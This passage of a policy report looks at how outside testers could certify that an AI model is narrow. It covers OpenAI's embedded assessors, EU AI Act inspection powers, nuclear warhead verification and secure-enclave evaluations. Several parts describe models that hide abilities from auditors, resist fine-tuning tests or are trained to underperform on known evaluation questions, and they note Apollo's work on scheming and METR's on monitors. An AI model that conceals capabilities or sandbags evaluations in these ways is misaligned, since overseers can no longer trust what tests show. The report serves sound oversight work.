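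The companies worried most that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A person who knew about earlier dealings pointed out that the secrets a company most wants to redact can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

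The training records that a tester needs to certify a model as narrow are almost exactly the ones a competitor would most like to copy.

### The four agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers), Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that builds tools for analysing the inside of models). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the staff responsible.

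The individual agreements are narrower than this list and vary widely. Apollo's is the best documented. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions code, datasets, queries to intermediate checkpoints and the results of reinforcement learning, including the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for METR and Goodfire, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes the plans for Transluce.

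| Assessor | What it studies | What it can examine | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, records of reinforcement learning, approved staff | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and whether monitors catch such behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run; second study agreed only provisionally |
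| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own safety tests after training are good enough | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | Second stage in 2027, on how test results affect release decisions |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the models' internal workings | Model internals, using Goodfire's own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings |

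OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is less extensive than the one METR proposed in October. In that proposal, METR said that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions.

Goodfire probably has the deepest access to the models, but it is the least like an independent inspector. Mowshowitz thinks its agreement resembles contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

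### What OpenAI kept back

Apollo can examine only the models, time periods and questions that it and OpenAI have agreed on. Within those limits, OpenAI can still withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but this is hard for an outsider to check because almost any training record could count as intellectual property.

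OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo may also disclose redactions and explain how they limit its conclusions, which gives readers more information than they got from the summer review of the monitoring system.

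Critics said this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be actually allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find what they have overlooked. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that the company approves the members of some teams and sets different terms for each assessor.

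OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to invite credible critics in, but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the much stronger promise of 12 September.

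The argument became more heated because OpenAI had fired three safety employees, who said afterwards that they worried the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and he called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI defended the programme, but Boise State Public Radio gives no explanation from the company for the dismissals, so it would be premature to treat them as punishment for supporting outside access. Whatever the reason for Korbak's dismissal, the published terms support his complaint about the programme, since an employee working on the same questions would not normally need the company's approval to speak to each colleague.

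### Anthropic and Faculty

Anthropic pledged first but had published less detail about its arrangements. In September it named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. At the time, it said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

If Anthropic's right to approve reports from new firms applies to Faculty, Anthropic can block a Faculty report it dislikes, at least while the relationship is new. That might be tolerable in a research partnership, but it would make a certificate worthless, because a developer could block every finding that its model wasn't narrow.

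### What this access would add to a certificate

If a company seeking an exemption for a protein model gave a tester the terms Apollo had, the tester could search the training data and query checkpoints from different stages of training, perhaps including some from before the company concealed an ability. The auditors of Cedar and Oak had no such history.

Apollo Research made a similar case in July for what it calls training-run assessments. It argued that testing the final checkpoint will not be enough to show whether a model is scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). It wanted third parties to examine intermediate checkpoints, datasets, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. The developer's response would also help evaluators judge whether a model is narrow. For example, they might learn from the logs that engineers noticed a protein model completing English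 sentences and added a filter instead of removing the English text from its training data.

These assessments concentrate on post-training, when a developer shapes the model's behaviour after its initial training, and METR's covers a single run of reinforcement learning. A protein model would most likely pick up English or programming earlier, during pre-training on a large dataset. A certifier would have to ask for the pre-training records, which are larger and probably at least as valuable to a competitor. Choi and colleagues' protocol covers pre-training but not reinforcement learning, so a model that went through both would need both kinds of examination.

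The restriction to agreed models and periods would seriously weaken a certificate, because random re-runs are reliable only if the tester can draw segments from all of training. If the developer opens nine-tenths of the run and keeps all the false segments in the remaining tenth, the tester cannot find one, however many segments it re-runs. The tester therefore needs to be able to choose any period, even if it checks only a few.

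It is also unclear whether outside testers can fine-tune the models. OpenAI promises Apollo the tools and computing power for independent testing, which might include fine-tuning, but UA.News describes Apollo's access to checkpoints as the ability to query them. METR's terms allow "elicitation experiments" on one run without specifying what kind. A tester who could only query the final model and the checkpoints would still miss an ability that the developer had concealed throughout training. Letting the tester fine-tune a copy on the company's own machines would reveal less about how the company built the model than its code and training data do, so a company that has already agreed to share those has little reason to refuse.

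The amount of staff time is encouraging. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, at about 160 hours a month each, they will have

6 × 4 × 160 = 3,840 person-hours,

or 16 times as long as the auditors of Cedar and Oak had for five models. At four person-hours for each domain, that would be enough to run fine-tuning tests on one model in 960 domains. Few applicants would need that many, and a certification office could not afford it for every model, but it does suggest that a lack of time is a choice and not a fixed limit on outside testing.

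Interviews and internal messages matter less for narrowness than for alignment, because testers can learn much about whether a protein model can be taught to program by experimenting on it. Staff are most useful when a tester doubts that the training record is complete. If the developer published no hashes during training, an engineer who remembers a second dataset may be the tester's only clue. Apollo's rule on confirming what employees say would do little harm here, because a tester who hears about English training data can look for it and cite what they find.

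Redactions would also do less harm in a certificate than in a public report on alignment. Readers of Apollo's reports need the evidence to judge a complicated argument for themselves. A certificate mainly has to state which model passed, which domains the tester examined, and what access the tester had. It should also list every request from the tester that the developer refused. Publishing all of this wouldn't reveal how to build the model. But readers would have to trust the tester, which is harder for a government if a company in another country chose the tester and could withhold evidence.

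### Who can afford to refuse

Evaluators currently depend on the companies they examine. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its assessments, but that companies have given it access and free use of their models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for such privileged access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack but admitted to feeling some pressure. They said the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted their report.

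A developer applying for an exemption would be in a weaker position than OpenAI is now. OpenAI can turn an evaluator away and keep training, but under a halt, a company without a certificate would have to stop. If a dataset were missing, the tester could refuse the certificate without having to persuade anyone that the dataset was important. This is the main reason to expect certifiers could get more access than Apollo did, even where no law compels developers to provide it. Certifiers would need the extra access because dishonest developers, with more at stake, would have a stronger motive to falsify their records.

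METR lists three assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, all carried out without the companies' involvement. METR could test what those models do, but had to rely on the developers' own accounts of how they were made.

The proposed ban on working at two companies at once would be awkward for a certification office, because its staff would routinely examine competing protein models and each examination could last months. The office could assign separate teams to competing companies, but it would need many more specialists. Or it could have the same people examine competitors one after another, with a waiting period in between. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A company might accept such an arrangement from an office in its own country, where it could sue over a leak, but still refuse a foreign inspector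 whose government would want its secrets.

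## What European Union law lets an inspector demand

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their evaluators and could turn down any request. In the European Union, officials can demand access to some models and fine a developer who refuses. Their powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies to AI on the EU market wherever the developer is based. The Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models, so officials need a legal test to distinguish those models from others. A tester deciding whether a model is narrow would have to answer much the same question, although the Act wasn't written with a halt on training in mind.

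### How the law defines a general-purpose model

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many different products. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a company probably couldn't escape it by putting an amino-acid filter in front of a chatbot. It is less helpful when a developer has suppressed an ability in the weights, because it covers what a model "is capable of" and, unlike the Safety Report's 2025 wording, doesn't mention what someone could adapt the model to do.

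The definition gives no numbers for "significant" or "wide". The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how it interprets the definition in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines build on a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act), under which a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and has learned from a large amount of data through self-supervision, predicting one part of the data from another. The Commission thought it infeasible to list every relevant ability, so it presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (text, computer code or speech) or turn text into images or video.

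The Commission chose these outputs because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because images and video made from text also have many uses. It chose 10²³ FLOP as the typical amount of compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the figure draws on eight reference models, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

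The draft guidelines set the limit at 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised it after deciding that several smaller models in its sample, which non-commercial groups had built for research, didn't represent the models the law should cover. The decision was based on who built the models rather than how general they were.

The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions to the indicator. A model that doesn't meet it still counts as general-purpose if its abilities are wide, and one that meets it is excluded if its abilities are narrow. The guidelines describe eight specialised models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, that would fall outside the definition. The eight include models that play chess, simulate the weather, transcribe speech, sharpen images and generate music. The chess and weather models don't meet the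 indicator because they produce none of the listed outputs. The transcription model does meet it because it produces text, but the Commission excludes it if transcription is all it does well.

The recital alone would make Evo 2 a general-purpose model, since even its smaller version has 7 billion parameters. But under the guidelines, the Commission would probably treat Evo 2 like the weather model, because it produces only DNA sequences. The guidelines are therefore a better starting point for an exemption than the recital or Bengio and colleagues' note.

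### What an inspector needs to apply the test

An inspector can read the amount of computation from documents and check it against the training logs. Documents also show a model's purpose, which matters because the Commission's examples are all models "trained specifically for" some task. The type of output is harder to check from documents, because those for a disguised chatbot could leave out its ability to generate language.

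A tester can't determine the range of a model's abilities from documents. Each of the eight examples requires that the model can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, and a tester would have to establish this. The Commission leaves this to case-by-case assessment for now and says it may take benchmarks into account later.

Counting tasks wouldn't settle it either. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, give the example of a language model that translates posts on a social network. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction", and each description makes the model sound narrower than the last. They prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. That may be sensible for comparing software products, but it would be a mistake in a certificate, because a chatbot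 behind an amino-acid filter would count as narrow when it offers its users only one service.

The EU also has no office that certifies models as narrow. Developers apply the test to themselves, and the guidelines exist partly to help them do so.

### Access to general-purpose models

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It may start with what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which the developer explains its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, under *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (Springlex's edition). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement and notes that developers face fines for incomplete or misleading answers.

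If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* (European Commission consolidated text) allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In either case, the Commission may request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must state the legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal.

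Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, access may include the model's weights, which Article 92 doesn't mention. It may also include the source code, the machines that host the model, the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use, and everything the developer's own employees can see. The access has to suit the aims of the evaluation, and the developer can't impose technical limits that materially impede it.

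The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which helps keep the test questions secret.

On paper, officials can demand white-box access, while Apollo had to negotiate its access with OpenAI. The Commission picks its outside experts. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, so METR and Apollo might struggle to qualify after working inside OpenAI. Developers can object to an expert but can't veto the choice.

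These powers would still leave a certifier short of evidence. Training data isn't on the regulation's list of what access may include. The Commission could request it as additional information under Article 91, or argue that employees can see it, but a developer might contest either approach.

A more basic problem is that Articles 91 and 92 apply to providers of general-purpose models. A developer who says its protein model is narrow could argue that the Commission has no right to examine it, even though the examination would show whether that claim is true. A law that exempts narrow models from a halt could avoid this problem by requiring every applicant for the exemption to grant access to its model.

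### Data first and source code last

The Act gives inspectors separate powers over high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on how people use it, for example in border control or as part of a regulated product, so a protein model used in a laboratory would rarely qualify. But *Article 74*, also in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out the order in which inspectors get access more explicitly than Article 92 does.

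National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, get full access to the documentation and to the datasets the developer used for training, validation and testing. This access must be relevant and limited to what they need for their work. They can see source code only if they make a reasoned request and need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Tests and checks based on the developer's data and documentation must also have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

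| | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand access | The Commission | National authorities |
| Training data | Not named in the list of access | Full access, where relevant and necessary |
| Weights | Named in the 2026 regulation | Not named |
| Source code | Available if it suits the aims of the evaluation | Available only as a last resort |

A certifier would want the weights from the first column and the training data from the second.

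The Future of Life Institute's *Article 74* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the article began to apply. However, an amending law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postpones the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Authorities can request source code only to check the requirements for high-risk systems, so they will probably have little reason to use that power before December 2027.

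### Confidentiality and the limits of the Act

*Article 78 Confidentiality*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in full, requires anyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must store it securely, and must delete it once they no longer need it. For certain high-risk systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities develop themselves, the technical documentation must stay on those authorities' premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it or a copy.

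Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Secrets that a developer shows to an EU inspector may therefore leave the EU.

These powers do not cover all models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act also excludes models developed and used only for scientific research, which could include many protein models, and most development work before a model goes on the market.

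The last exclusion would be a particular problem under a halt, because a developer would need permission before starting a large training run, and inspectors might want to monitor the run in progress. The Act places few obligations on developers until they have a product to sell.

### Twenty days under the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, allows outside evaluators to examine a model before its release. As Charnock and colleagues explain, signatories agree to give evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". The Code doesn't say what these phrases require.

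Charnock and colleagues match the phrases to their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, black-box access (AL1) could satisfy the Code, and they think it might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. They suggest white-box access (AL3) where the decision to deploy a model depends on the evaluation. A developer would need a certificate of narrowness to use its model, so certification would seem to call for AL3.

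The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week each, about a quarter of that. The Commission couldn't have fined anyone for this in 2025, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give the date on which the powers began, but mention no evaluation and no request for weights or source code. This omission is weak evidence about what officials have done. An evaluation for compliance comes only after written questions have not produced enough information, and confidentiality duties could keep a request secret. The Commission may also prefer to settle disputes through dialogue. It expected developers to cooperate informally with the AI Office during the year before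 enforcement began, and models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The 2026 regulation is therefore better evidence of what officials may demand than of what a reluctant developer would hand over. A company might dispute whether the weights were necessary, or offer to run the tests itself. The Commission can block a model from the market before formal proceedings begin, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious harm to the public interest and initial evidence of an infringement. A delay in providing training code might not meet that standard on its own.

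### Why source code as a last resort suits honest developers better

An advantage of Article 74's last-resort rule is that most developers would never have to show their source code, and inspectors couldn't ask for it out of curiosity or to help a competitor. The rule also suits ordinary faulty products, because an inspector has a reason to look further if a system makes mistakes that the documentation can't explain.

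The rule works badly when a model conceals an ability, because the test results then give no reason to look further. In the auditing game, the auditors at first suspected every model except Cedar, which was broadly hiding its abilities. If they had needed grounds for suspicion before fine-tuning a model, they would not have fine-tuned Cedar.

An inspector could argue that ordinary tests are always insufficient to prove that an ability is absent, so the rule's second condition is always met. That argument is sound for a certificate of narrowness, but a developer could reply that the tests must have "proved insufficient" for its particular model. It would be safer for the exemption rules to state that passing black-box tests is never enough.

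The first examination of every applicant could then include fine-tuning on the developer's own machines. Access to source code could come later, since the code shows how the developer trained a model but not what the model learned. An inspector who wanted to re-run part of the training would still need to run the code but might not need to read it.

The certification office could also choose some applicants at random for a full inspection, however well their models did in the tests. If it chose one in five, a developer with a perfectly disguised chatbot would still face a 20 per cent chance that inspectors would examine its code and training data. Honest developers would face the same chance, so they would give up some of the secrecy that the last-resort rule protects.

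## Testing without seeing: warhead inspections and secure enclaves

European law protects a developer's secrets by limiting which officials may see them and how they may use them. Arms control experts have taken a different approach. For more than thirty years, they have tried to build devices that examine a nuclear warhead and show the inspector only whether it passed. Since 2024, several teams have done something similar for AI models, using processors that can keep data hidden even from the computer's owner.

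### One device that both sides have to trust

Suppose two states agree to dismantle some of their warheads. An inspector needs to know that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead, because the host could dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon. Radiation readings could show whether it is real, but they would also reveal the warhead's contents and design.

An information barrier is meant to let inspectors check a warhead without learning its design. It is a closed case that holds a radiation detector and a small computer. The computer compares the readings with values both sides agreed on in advance, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, then turns on a green or red light. The readings never leave the case.

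Both sides now have to trust the case. The inspector has to worry that a case built by the host will show a green light whatever is in the container, and the host has to worry that one built by the inspector will store the readings or secretly transmit them. Either side could check the device by taking it away to examine after the measurement, but the other side can't allow that. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex, which makes it hard for either side to be sure of them.

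Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so they needed a barrier that would satisfy an inspector without revealing anything about weapon design, and they developed one. In a mock inspection in Norway in 2009, they swapped roles, with the Norwegians playing the nuclear power and the British playing the inspectors. A radioactive source stood in for the weapon.

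Joint design helps, but it hasn't led to a device that nuclear rivals use on each other's warheads. Lepowsky, Jeon and Glaser (2021), in *The Absent-Minded Inspector*, report that, with few exceptions, three decades of research have made only limited progress towards getting such devices approved. They blame the security concerns of measuring a real weapon.

### Comparing two warheads without recording either

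Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a test that avoids collecting the secret readings. The test is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof and compares a warhead with a reference item that the inspector already accepts as genuine.

A beam of neutrons passes through each item and reaches an array of detectors on the other side. Normally the detectors would record a picture of the item's interior, much like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each array beforehand with the negative of the picture. Let c(x) be the number of neutrons that reach position x behind a genuine item, and let N be a fixed maximum. The host preloads N − c(x), so after the test the detector at x reads

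(N − c(x)) + c(x) = N

A genuine item therefore gives the same reading everywhere, apart from chance variation, and the inspector sees a blank picture. If the host has removed or replaced material, a different number of neutrons, c′(x), gets through. The reading becomes N + c′(x) − c(x), and the picture is no longer blank. The detectors are tubes in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so they contain no electronics to tamper with.

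A dishonest host could preload one array with the negative of a fake. The inspector therefore chooses at random which array goes behind which item. Half the time, the doctored array ends up behind the genuine reference item, which exposes the fraud. The host's chance of going undetected for n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ, or about 3 per cent after five. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

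The 2014 results came from calculations. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* describes a later experiment in which Sébastien Philippe and colleagues compared real objects without revealing sensitive information about them.

This kind of test would add little to a certificate of narrowness. It shows that two objects are the same, which a hash already does for two model files with very little computation. There is also no reference item for narrowness, since two equally narrow protein models can have completely different weights. Inspectors of narrow models can learn more from a simpler check, which American and Russian inspectors could use to confirm that an object was not a nuclear weapon.

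### New START's checks on objects declared non-nuclear

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. When the host country declared an object at an inspected site non-nuclear, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. Sandia National Laboratories, the American weapons laboratory that built the detectors, first designed them in the late 1980s to tell banned missiles from permitted ones under an earlier treaty.

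The treaty partners dealt with mutual suspicion by letting the host examine the inspectors' equipment. Under the first START treaty, according to a document from its Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the host had up to 30 days after receiving a detector to decide whether the inspectors could use it. Russian officials spent 30 days examining Sandia's newest version of the detector before inspectors took it to Russia.

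The host had much less to fear than in a warhead inspection. If the declaration was true, there was no weapon in front of the detector and so no weapon design to protect. Lepowsky and colleagues expect that checks of this kind need at most a simple information barrier. The owner of a narrow AI model, however, needs protection even when the declaration is true, because the weights of a genuine protein model are still valuable to a competitor.

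Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed systems, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024). Neither Sandia nor the Center reports how often inspectors used the detectors. The checks are good evidence that two rivals can agree on a device to confirm that an object is not nuclear, but they are only weak evidence of how well it would detect cheating.

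The neutron detectors could also miss weapons made only with uranium. Of the two materials that make nuclear weapons work, only plutonium emits many neutrons, so a low reading could rule out only a plutonium weapon. Fine-tuning tests similarly can't rule out capabilities in domains the tester leaves out.

### How to keep "absent" apart from "hidden"

Lepowsky and colleagues built a prototype that measures gamma rays, which both materials emit. Gamma rays are easier to block than neutrons, so a dishonest host could hide a weapon behind lead. The inspector checks for shielding by placing a radioactive source of known strength behind the container and measuring how much of the source's radiation gets through. Then the inspector removes the source and measures the container alone.

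The sensitivity of the measurement depends on time. If the background radiation produces B counts per second and the measurement lasts T seconds, the smallest extra signal S that the device can reliably detect is given by

S × T = z² + 2z√(2BT)

where z is 2.33 for a 99 per cent chance of detection and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. With the background of 2.95 counts per second that Lepowsky and colleagues measured in the plutonium range, a ten-minute measurement can detect an extra 0.47 counts per second.

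The device gives one of three results. A signal above the threshold is an anomaly. If there is no signal and not too much shielding, the device confirms absence. If there is no signal but the shielding could have hidden a weapon, the result is inconclusive. In simulations with about half an inch of lead, the device detected a kilogram of plutonium in 0.03 seconds and four kilograms of enriched uranium in about 17 minutes.

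A certificate of narrowness would benefit from the same three results. A tester who suspects that fine-tuning didn't work properly should be able to report an inconclusive test instead of having to pass the model or accuse the developer. The tester can also create an equivalent of the reference source by teaching a copy of the model a skill and having someone hide it the way a dishonest developer might. If the test doesn't find the hidden skill, a low score on the original model is weak evidence that the model is narrow.

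The comparison with warheads is limited because a hidden ability in a model emits no signal comparable to plutonium's radiation. Plutonium emits radiation whatever its owner wants, so a long enough measurement through thin enough shielding will detect it. In Le and colleagues' experiment, the circuit-broken model that resisted fine-tuning still had its ability, and longer testing with the same method might never have found it.

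### The end of New START inspections

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, which ended the treaty's verification procedures in practice, according to *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023). The treaty expired in February 2026.

Podvig, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, ran a trial of absence checks about two weeks after the suspension. He and his partners treated a former air defence site in Switzerland as a nuclear weapons store that its owner had declared empty. They wrote an inspection protocol, took two kinds of radiation measurements on objects there, and compared their findings with satellite images. The experiment tested the procedures, but all the participants wanted it to succeed.

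Real rivals have been less willing. When the United States and Russia discussed a freeze on all their warheads in 2020, Russia said the "intrusive verification measures" that the Americans proposed were unacceptable. Podvig notes that no previous treaty had covered the warheads themselves. Even New START counted only warheads mounted on deployed missiles, so neither country had to disclose anything about those in storage.

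### How a test inside a secure enclave works

An AI developer has reasons for secrecy much like those of a nuclear state. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that governments increasingly treat the security of model weights as a national security issue. The inspector also needs to keep the test questions secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that a developer who knows them could train a model to underperform on them.

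A secure enclave can protect both secrets. It is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that not even the owner of the machine can read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can use one to test a model. Applied to a protein model whose developer wants an exemption, the procedure would go like this:

1. The host or the inspector starts an enclave on a suitable machine, using software that both have agreed on. Whoever starts it can switch it off but can't look inside.
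2. The processor computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads and signs the results with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation. Each side checks that the signature is genuine and recent, and that the hashes match the software it expects. If the source code is public, anyone can build the software again and work out what the hashes should be.
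3. The developer encrypts the model's weights so that only this enclave can read them, and sends them in. The inspector does the same with the test questions.
4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. A side that wants to keep part of its code secret can black it out, as long as a program confirms that the hidden part uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
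5. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result. It then shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a step useful for certificates. The enclave signs and publishes a record that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. When the owner later deploys the model, it runs in another enclave, which first checks that the model's hash matches the one in the record. Each answer then comes with a signature showing that the tested model produced it. This would stop a company from passing the test with a real protein model and then running a disguised chatbot, at least on machines the inspector knows about.

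### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Three pilots have tried this on language models.

| Pilot | Model | Test | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI, 2024 | GPT-2, as a stand-in | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Nvidia H100 and an AMD processor, in Microsoft's cloud |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Amazon processors, no graphics chip |
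| Google DeepMind and partners, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unpublished prompts | Nvidia H100 and an Intel processor, in Google's cloud |

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the British institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the aim was to find out whether two organisations could agree on a test. Writing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that went on moving the files, running the model and returning the result. The model was GPT-2, which is public, so it didn't matter that the evaluators could see its full architecture. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot protected no real secrets.

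Schnabl and colleagues give the clearest figures on cost. Their enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same number of tokens cost $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics chip, which produced 202 tokens per second. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent, but it needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the cost. Most of the difference came from doing without a graphics chip.

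The time and money required would be manageable for a small test. If a tester sent 3,000 programming tasks and each answer took 500 tokens, the enclave would need about nine days and cost $87. The graphics chip would need about two hours and cost less than $2.

The compression is a bigger problem for a certificate. Schnabl and colleagues stored each parameter in 4 bits to fit the model into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model on the graphics chip scored 58.9. The researchers attribute the gap to the compression and to a difference in how much text the two versions could take in. A seven-point loss is harmless when an auditor is checking for toxic language, but it could let a general model pass a test of narrowness.

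Enclaves that include a graphics chip avoid this. Nvidia puts the slowdown on an H100 at less than 5 per cent. Both OpenMined teams cite that figure, but neither reports measuring it. Schnabl and colleagues expected a graphics-chip version of their system to have an overhead of around five times.

Google DeepMind announced the third pilot in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first test of its kind on a company's private, advanced model. AVERI, an institute that develops methods for auditing AI, supplied prompts on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The prompts came from a reserve set held by the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. The pilot kept the model's weights hidden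 from the evaluators and the prompts hidden from Google.

Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but the machine had a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, that leaves room for at most 40 billion parameters. Trask and colleagues write that larger models will need groups of machines, which enclaves don't yet handle well. Many narrow models would fit on one H100. Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model would take up 6 gigabytes and the smaller Evo 2 about 14, though the larger Evo 2 would fill the entire memory, leaving no room to process DNA.

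Enclaves are also used to test models that are narrow by any definition. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports on a platform where medical models run on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. These tests check how well a model does its declared job, which is easier than checking that it can't do anything else.

### Fine-tuning and probing have not been tried

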